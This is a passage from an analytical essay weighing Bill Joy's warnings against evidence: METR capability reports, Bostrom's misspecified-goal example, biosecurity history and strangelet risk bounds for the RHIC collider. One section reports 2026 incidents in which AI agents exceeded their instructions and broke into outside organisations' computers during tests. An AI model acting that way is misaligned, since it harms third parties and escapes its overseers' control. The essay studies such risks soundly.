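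In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had included longer and more open-ended tasks, with uneven results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Brown and Duguid's remark about judgement and initiative has lasted better than the rest of their description, although the test-design result does not put the systems below a five-year-old, who could not design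 a useful test either.

The writer Ramez Naam found a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He compared METR's graph with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Measured by the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time, progress between June and October 2026 was much slower than the graph implied. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual research work.

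A report that METR published on 5 November bears more directly on Joy's "evolved copies". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in developing AI, though it warned that this share was very uncertain. If METR is right, nobody could have predicted the acceleration from hardware trends. But Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. The company also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

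Physical robots have improved much less than software. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but robots still do badly at handling soft or unfamiliar objects and at working unsupervised in cluttered places such as an ordinary kitchen. Moravec said in the 1980s that it would be easier to make computers match an adult's performance on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's perception and movement. He was right, which counts against his hope that humanlike robots would follow soon after the hardware was available.

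The lag matters for Joy's claim that it is only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species. Making copies is a small step for software, which can be copied onto another suitable computer in minutes, as long as someone supplies the computers. It is a very large step for robots, which would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, or get people to run them.

### Whether able machines would be dangerous

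Whether machines would harm people is a separate question from what they can do. The debaters had several answers, including two in which the machines do not malfunction. Moravec thought robots would outbid people for resources. Joy was also troubled by a passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, who argued that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

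Bostrom described a different danger in 2002. He imagined someone giving a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, and the machine turning the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked. Bostrom called the mistake elevating a subgoal to a supergoal. The person wanted the answer as one good thing among many, but the programmers built a machine that puts the answer above everything else. Greater intelligence makes this worse because the machine can find more ways to get matter and energy.

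Bostrom's example is a good reply to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically understand and share its maker's wishes. It does not show how likely the mistake is, and Bostrom did not estimate the probability. He also explicitly assumed that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to annihilate humankind. Trends in computing power and in the length of programming tasks are not evidence for that assumption.

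In 2026 AI companies reported several incidents in which software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exceeded their instructions. Some agents in security tests broke into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents show that an existing system can pursue an assigned task by means its developers did not want, and that developers can fail to contain it. Bostrom's example begins in the same way, but the agents were far less powerful than the system he imagined, and people discovered what they had done and stopped them. Developers had also told some of the agents to attack computers as part of a test, so a break-in was less surprising than it would have been from a program doing bookkeeping.

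The incidents are strong evidence that badly specified goals are a practical problem, because such incidents would be unlikely otherwise. They are much weaker evidence that such a fault will kill everyone, because small, correctable failures would be likely early on whether the problem later became catastrophic or engineers brought it under control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They distinguished inventing AI methods from building products and from the slow process of organisations learning to use them. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Brown and Duguid had also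 argued in 2000 that social factors would slow technological change, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not need to claim that machines could not learn, so their argument can hold even if the technology advances a great deal.

They also answered examples like Bostrom's by arguing that a system that took its instructions so literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They argued that even if people cannot perfect a system's goals, they can limit its power by restricting its access, monitoring it and keeping humans in charge of important decisions.

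The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this account. Developers found some of the faults during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped, but the agents reached external computers while the tests were still running. Regulators, lawyers and customers also slow down a hospital or a bank, whereas an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. METR thinks it has found the acceleration at Anthropic in this internal use.

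Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks in METR's November update, and that researchers needed to do much more work to understand them. Those results matter to both sides because choosing a research direction takes judgement. As long as AI systems remain poor at choosing a direction, people will have to direct the research that improves them.

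## What laboratory results and past attacks show about engineered disease

Germs already copy themselves, which showed that a self-copying weapon was physically possible without the need for a blueprint or a trend line. Biologists could also alter a virus, infect animals with it and count the deaths. No other danger on Joy's list had direct experiments behind it. The debaters disagreed about how much they could learn from a result in mice, or from an attack that killed five people, about a disease that might threaten everyone.

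### Three laboratory results

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two scientists in Canberra, altered the mousepox virus in the hope of making mice, a serious pest in Australia, infertile. According to *Killer virus*, a *New Scientist* report from January 2001, mousepox normally caused only mild symptoms in this type of mouse, but the altered virus killed every unvaccinated animal within nine days. A vaccine that would normally have protected the mice worked in only half of them.

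Some later accounts report higher death rates. *Dual-use decision making*, an article on research policy, gives a rate of 100% for vaccinated mice as well. The difference matters because a vaccine that protects half its recipients would still slow an epidemic considerably. The *New Scientist* figure is probably more reliable, since it comes from a report at the time that quoted Jackson directly.

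Mousepox is a close relative of smallpox, and Jackson thought a similar change would make smallpox much deadlier. The New York Times reported that US government experts suspected that secret stocks of smallpox existed besides the official ones in the United States and Russia. Ken Alibek, who had helped to lead the Soviet biological weapons programme, commented that some engineered germ could overcome any given vaccine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study*. Jackson believed that *New Scientist* had sensationalised the work.

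The experiment supports Joy's claim that engineers overestimate their ability to design things that work as intended, since two specialists were trying to make a contraceptive. It is much weaker evidence about a human epidemic. Nobody has shown that the change would have the same effect in people, and deaths among infected mice do not measure how easily a virus spreads between hosts. A virus that kills quickly also has less time to spread.

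In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Until then, preventing the misuse of a dangerous virus had mostly meant guarding the freezers that held it. But many virologists had expected the synthesis to work, so they had little reason to become more worried when it did. A later case was harder to dismiss. In *Wagering on catastrophe*, written with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) recalled that a Canadian team had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could do the same with smallpox.

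The 1918 influenza virus killed perhaps 50 million people. In 2005 American scientists reported that they had reconstructed it and that it killed mice within days. The effects of a release today would differ from those of 1918, because most people have since caught some descendant of the virus and have partial immunity, and doctors now have vaccines, antiviral drugs and antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed infection.

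### Who should decide what biologists publish

Critics of the mousepox paper complained that Jackson and Ramshaw had alerted terrorists to a new kind of weapon. The Australian government judged publication safer because, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains, officials feared that another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Publication could plausibly both alert terrorists and prevent such an accident, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either effect.

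In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a way of handling such cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Earlier proposals had concentrated on who could obtain dangerous germs, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The Fink report also dealt with knowledge, and introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for useful research that others could misuse. It recommended that scientists review seven kinds of experiment in advance, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective. The committee left most of the judgement to scientists and journals, so its proposals were far milder than Joy's call for relinquishment.

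They also achieved less than the committee hoped. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, wrote that people had largely ignored the issue until the dispute over papers on a more transmissible form of H5N1 bird flu. They thought the "dual use" label had failed to identify the research that needed extra scrutiny. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, observed that scientists, like most interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves, and called for independent review as a condition of federal funding.

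That condition would not cover much of the research. A pharmaceutical company paid for the horsepox work, and *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* puts the government share of life science funding at less than half. The gene-splicing pause that Dyson cited took place in a smaller field, where biologists could agree more easily.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

In late June 1993, people living near the Tokyo headquarters of the cult Aum Shinrikyo complained of a foul smell, and officials saw mist coming from the roof. Cult members later admitted they had been trying to spread anthrax, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022) recounts. Doctors recorded no cases. Years later, scientists tested a stored sample and found a practically harmless strain that vets use as an animal vaccine.

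In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) drew the sceptical conclusion that a lone amateur was most unlikely to make a biological weapon capable of mass killing. The cult had failed to make one despite having plenty of money, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a longer investigation in which his team interviewed cult members, including some on death row. The resulting report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), offered some support to each side. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But the cult did not give up. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. Fox News' *Terror cult's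 persistence key to WMD attack* highlighted the report's other lesson, that even a marginal group can succeed with persistence and luck.

These readings are compatible. Rosenau described how hard the job was for one group in the 1990s, while Danzig's team also asked what such a group might do with more time. The record is too short to show how likely the next group is to succeed. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, counted only two known private attempts of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Even if each had a 50% chance of causing mass death, there was a one in four chance that both would fall short.

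The anthrax letters sent to American senators and news organisations in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one person could carry out a biological attack, as Joy and Rees feared, but Ivins had spent about twenty years acquiring the skill at a government laboratory.

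Anthrax also lacks the self-sustaining spread on which Joy's argument depended. It multiplies inside a victim but very rarely passes from one person to another, so the letters and the Tokyo mist are a poor test of what would happen with a contagious disease.

### Whether knowledge is enough

Joy had claimed that knowledge alone would be enough to make the new weapons, and Danzig's remark about hands-on skill contradicts him. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a claim close to Joy's in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked without a teacher on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to also use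 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with their safety filters switched off.

Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the main sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with models did somewhat better at four of the five separate tasks and generally got further before stopping. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands.

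Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them, overestimating both the novices' ability and how much the models would help. But because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. A null result was therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the odds.

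The trial supports the sceptics' view of beginners in 2025, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. In other respects the trial may understate the danger, since newer models are more capable and a trained biologist can spot model mistakes that a novice would miss. A failure rate of about 19 in 20 among beginners is also less reassuring if, as Rees imagined, millions of people are in a position to try.

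### The Soviet programme and Joy's model treaty

The Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy used as a model for relinquishment. It ran much of its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had helped to end the American biological weapons programme, at first found this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that disproved it by showing that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

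The Soviet case is a serious problem for Joy's proposal. If a programme with tens of thousands of staff could stay largely hidden for years, inspectors would have much more trouble finding a dozen people in a rented laboratory. However, the convention had no inspectors, while Joy had asked for verification on an unprecedented scale. The case shows that a promise without inspections can fail, but not how well inspections would have worked.

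Alibek's story gives some reason to think inspections would have helped. He said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites as part of an exchange of visits, found no sign of a programme, and later left for the United States. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that they would miss cheats. It also raised an objection Joy had foreseen, that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

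The programme also casts doubt on Joy's timetable. Soviet biologists needed large plants and a state budget to make their weapons, which fits his description of the twentieth century. Neither Aum nor Hong's novices came close to showing that a small group can now make such weapons without either.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website where people back public forecasts with money for charity, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning by 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes a version from Rees's book in which the stake was $1,000 and the event had to kill a million people, whereas "casualties" on the website could include people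 who needed hospital treatment.

Pinker accepted the $400 bet in 2017. He argued that people find a disaster probable when they can easily imagine it, and that audiences take pessimists more seriously than optimists. He also thought that unprecedented extreme events were unlikely, that very few people want to cause senseless destruction, and that even fewer of them have the skill to engineer a germ. His claim about precedent is open to question. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

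Covid-19 then caused about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020, by the science writer Matt Ridley's count. Ridley argued in *Wuhan wager* that Rees had won the bet. But Rees had worded it to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence.

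In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this rule from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020), which closed with the answer "No" on 2 January 2025. Pinker therefore won, though shortly beforehand he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) called the bet's original terms "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that his victory would not resolve the scientific question.

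The rule was clear, but it was a poor test of where the virus came from. Most of the agencies had taken no position, and Ridley, who favours the leak theory, expected them to stay silent whatever had happened. A "No" was almost as likely if the virus had escaped from a laboratory as if it had come from an animal, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change anyone's mind. The test also left out intelligence agencies, some of which leaned towards a leak.

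In June 2025 a panel of 27 experts that advises the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19. WHO (2025) added that a laboratory leak remained possible, and that China had still not shared early genetic sequences or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reported in August that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's Covid response, now considered a leak the most likely explanation, but his opinion does not replace the missing records.

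If the virus did leak, Rees was right about the scale and date of a possible accident. But those responsible would have been professionals at a large institute, not the lone misfits who worried him most.

### From mass death to extinction

The bet was about a million casualties, which would be a terrible disaster but would not threaten the survival of the species. The known cases fell very far short of causing human extinction.

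| Event | Origin | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella attack by the Rajneeshee cult, Oregon, 1984 | Attack | None, though 751 people fell ill | None |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Attack | 5 | Negligible |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident | At least 66 | Negligible |
| Covid-19, 2020 and 2021 | Disputed | About 15 million | 0.2% |
| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | Natural | Perhaps 50 million | 3% |

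Forecasters can use the historical record to estimate the risk of mass death from disease. Some put the chance that a disease will kill more than 1% of humanity within a few years at about 0.3% per year, or about 26% over a century (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰), not including the risk from engineered disease. There is no historical base rate for human extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites researchers who put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next hundred years above 1 in 10,000 and possibly as high as 1 in 100.

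*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that even the low end of such estimates for natural diseases is too high, because nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 to cause a single existential catastrophe. That is probably right about Covid-19, but it does not settle the question for a germ designed to kill, because the designer would not be picking at random from natural viruses.

Killing nearly everyone is still much easier than killing everyone. In 1950 Australian scientists released the virus that causes myxomatosis to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Then resistant rabbits multiplied, milder strains displaced the deadliest ones, and rabbits are still a pest in Australia. People are also spread over every continent and can isolate themselves on purpose. But disease does sometimes drive a species extinct. Ecologists blame a skin fungus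 for the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species. The fungus infects many species, so it can persist after one becomes rare.

### Mirror life

The most serious recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which might not need human hosts. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune systems. The group could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the concern.

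"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, not a probability, even with a 299-page technical report supporting it. But the case is better founded than the one for gray goo. Ordinary bacteria show that cells of this kind can work, and the laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same for mirror molecules. It is unclear how a mirror bacterium would fare in the ordinary world, where much of the food has the wrong handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* suggests that a lack of natural predators might make up for the shortage of usable food. Freitas faced a similar question about energy and materials for nanomachines, and in both cases nobody can safely test the complete answer.

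No laboratory has made a mirror organism, and most experts think it will take one to three decades, according to GESDA's *Inside the Mirror Biology Debate* (2026). Some of the scientists who issued the warning had hoped to create one but decided against it. ECOticias reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium and that two funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, had refused to pay for such work. This is closer to what Joy wanted than the 1972 convention was, because researchers gave up a specific goal before anyone reached it.

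It was also a fairly small sacrifice, since no company sells mirror bacteria. But individual mirror molecules could make good drugs because they break down slowly in the body. A policy brief from the United Nations University (UNU) warned that progress on such components could make a whole organism cheaper to build and let more people build one. Scientists who agree about the danger therefore disagree about which steps towards mirror bacteria to allow. The scientists who issued the warning believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) said that early work towards them had begun.

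At a meeting in 2025, organisers asked participants whether governments should prohibit research aimed explicitly at creating mirror organisms. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that 27% were in favour, 31% were against and 42% were unsure, but 80% thought governments should already be considering some form of regulation.

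## What safety calculations about particle colliders can establish

In 1999, newspapers asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions to draw on, whereas nobody knew enough about how mirror bacteria would live to calculate their danger. Some physicists tried to show that the risk from the collider was negligible. Their critics mostly agreed that it would not destroy the Earth, but disputed how small a probability anyone could prove.

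### The atmosphere and the three in a million

The physicists had a precedent in the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's heat would have to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and for the reaction to spread, the burning gas would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy to its surroundings. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a classified Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the gas would cool too fast, even if nitrogen fused more readily than anyone expected. Hot electrons, for example, lose energy to light when they scatter it. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) notes that this loss would stop the reaction even for a thermonuclear bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

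Konopinski and his colleagues allowed a distant chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no probability for it. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. By her account, he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent could not see how anyone had calculated this. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent recalled asking Hans Bethe, who had played a central role in the wartime work. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

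Kent still thought Compton had probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck. If so, Compton considered a risk of about three in a million acceptable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

### The strangelet scenario

The new machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet, but called a disaster "not plausible". Reporters took up the story. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists for a report: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe,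 Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself.

In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quickly rejected the possibility that a collision could create a black hole. Even if all of a collision's energy were squeezed into the smallest region they could justify, gravity would be too weak by a factor of 10^22. They also considered whether a collision might change empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had examined this possibility in 1983 by counting natural collisions. About 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached Earth, compared with 2 × 10^11 planned at RHIC over ten years.

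The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions were met.

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Astronomers had found none, and rough calculations made this unlikely but not impossible.
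2. A small lump must last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter. Theory suggests that surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones.
3. The stable form must have a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so a lump should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive.
4. A collision must be able to make one. A strangelet is cold and a gold collision is extremely hot, so physicists had compared the task to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

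A strangelet's charge matters because a positive one would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the wall like any other nucleus. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. If the strangelet consumed the whole planet, it would leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

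For the fourth condition they could estimate a probability. Experiments at lower energies had shown that each extra proton or neutron in a clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and physicists estimated that each strange quark makes it about five times rarer. The lightest clump, with two particles, forms in roughly every collision. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons would need 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks:

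0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46 per collision

Multiplying the estimated chance of producing a strangelet in one collision by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives about 2 × 10^−35. The estimate errs on the high side in one respect, because it assumes that a clump of the right ingredients always turns into a strangelet. But it also assumes that a rule fitted to ordinary small clumps holds for strangelets, which nobody has observed.

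### What the Moon and the stars contribute

Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They strike the Moon's surface directly because it has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. Over five billion years, the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, 50 million billion times as many collisions as RHIC would produce in a decade.

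The comparison isn't quite fair, though. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies forward at great speed, so a strangelet would probably break up as it ploughed through the soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest and survive. To allow for this, the panel supposed that a lunar strangelet was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. The 10^28 collisions then count as only 10^22. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were much above 1 in 10^22 per collision, the Moon should have been destroyed, so the risk over RHIC's lifetime is at most about:

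2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^22 = 2 × 10^−11, or 1 in 50 billion

This bound assumes that iron makes strangelets as readily as gold and that the lower energy is enough to make them. The panel had physical reasons for both assumptions. But if only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy can make strangelets, the Moon provides no useful limit, because cosmic rays as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron, and high-energy ones are rarer than low-energy ones.

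Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, considered a harder case in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They assumed that all strangelets are produced moving slowly relative to the centre of mass of the colliding nuclei. Strangelets made by cosmic rays striking the Moon would then move too fast to survive, so the physicists looked instead at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift among the gas until the gas formed a star, and would then consume the star in something like a supernova.

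Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The bound follows in four steps.

1. Over ten billion years, head-on cosmic-ray collisions would leave about 10^−41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy like ours.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10^57 cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would contain 10^16 × p strangelets on average.
3. A galaxy with 25 billion stars would therefore lose about 2.5 × 10^16 × p of them a year.
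4. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. If strangelets caused an extra half of that number, or 0.0025 a year, astronomers would have noticed. So p must be below 10^−19.

With 2 × 10^11 collisions, the risk over ten years is less than 2 × 10^−8, or 1 in 50 million. This bound is weaker than the panel's best lunar bound, but it does not rely on iron or on lower energies.

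The argument from stars by Dar and colleagues also has a gap. Suppose a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It could come to rest beside the collider and start growing, while strangelets made in space would decay before they reached a star. Kent (2000), acting as devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more gaps. Strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed, or become harmless on meeting hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet in space. He also worried that a harmless positive strangelet might reach the Sun inside a reused detector part on a spacecraft and start a runaway reaction there.

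A killer strangelet would need an odd combination of properties to be consistent with both sets of evidence. Jaffe and colleagues called some of the necessary assumptions bizarre, but admitted that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit. They added that finding a gap in such a limit does not make strangelets more likely to exist.

### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk of catastrophe comes to 2 × 10^−9 a year, or one expected catastrophe over 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound was therefore consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that period.

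Kent's main objection concerned ten years of running, for which the bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million. Six billion people were alive, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of 120 lives. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying the other bounds by the population gives the expected deaths they would allow.

| Evidence | What can make a strangelet | Largest risk allowed over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
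|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron striking iron, at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Gold striking iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron striking iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Gold striking iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Supernovae | Only the heaviest nuclei, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

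In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how the panel might have come to say this. On its first figures, if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a risk of 1 in 10,000. At that risk, the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average, and its chance of surviving would be e^−1, or 37%. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence takes about three expected strangelets, since e^−3 is 5%, so each lunar bound is three times weaker.

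Kent then compared the bounds with the limits that regulators set for other hazards. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep certain accidents below one in a million a year, and such an accident might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion deaths requires:

10^−6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 a year

The supernova bound is two million times higher. If future generations count equally, the limit becomes stricter still. Kent assumed a population of ten billion, with each person living a century, for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable. That makes 10^17 lives and lowers the acceptable risk to about 10^−22 a year. He conceded that this step was controversial.

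Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is an ordinary calculation of expected loss, and he would have needed to explain why it fails here. But 120 deaths is the expected loss only if the risk is as high as the evidence allows, and Kent himself thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. He refuted the claim that the bounds were reassuring enough without support from theory. He did not show, or claim, that RHIC was dangerous.

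Jaffe and colleagues accepted much of this. In a revised version they removed the comforting descriptions, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and wrote that they ultimately relied on "compelling physics arguments". They reasoned that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to be possible. Kent thought this position might be defensible, but it was not the one Brookhaven had publicised. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

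Some officials preferred to compare the bound with natural dangers. An asteroid has perhaps a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity in a given year, so a collider that adds less risk than that might seem tolerable. Kent replied that killing 10,000 people a year could not be excused in any industry by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He took more seriously the benefits of research, which can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible. Richard Posner later tried to estimate those benefits in money.

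Kent also took up the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero's concern about how scientists assess experiments that their own institutions want to run. If a safety report looks like publicity for a decision that managers have already made, people may stop trusting any scientist about risk. Brookhaven's director had chosen the panel. Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. That makes their reassurance a little more credible, but not much, because CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to join the discussion, and everyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk before the calculations began.

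### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the dispute was about what the calculations implied if they were correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what follows if the calculations might be wrong. They observed that a safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe assuming that its argument is sound.

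Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the total probability of X has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

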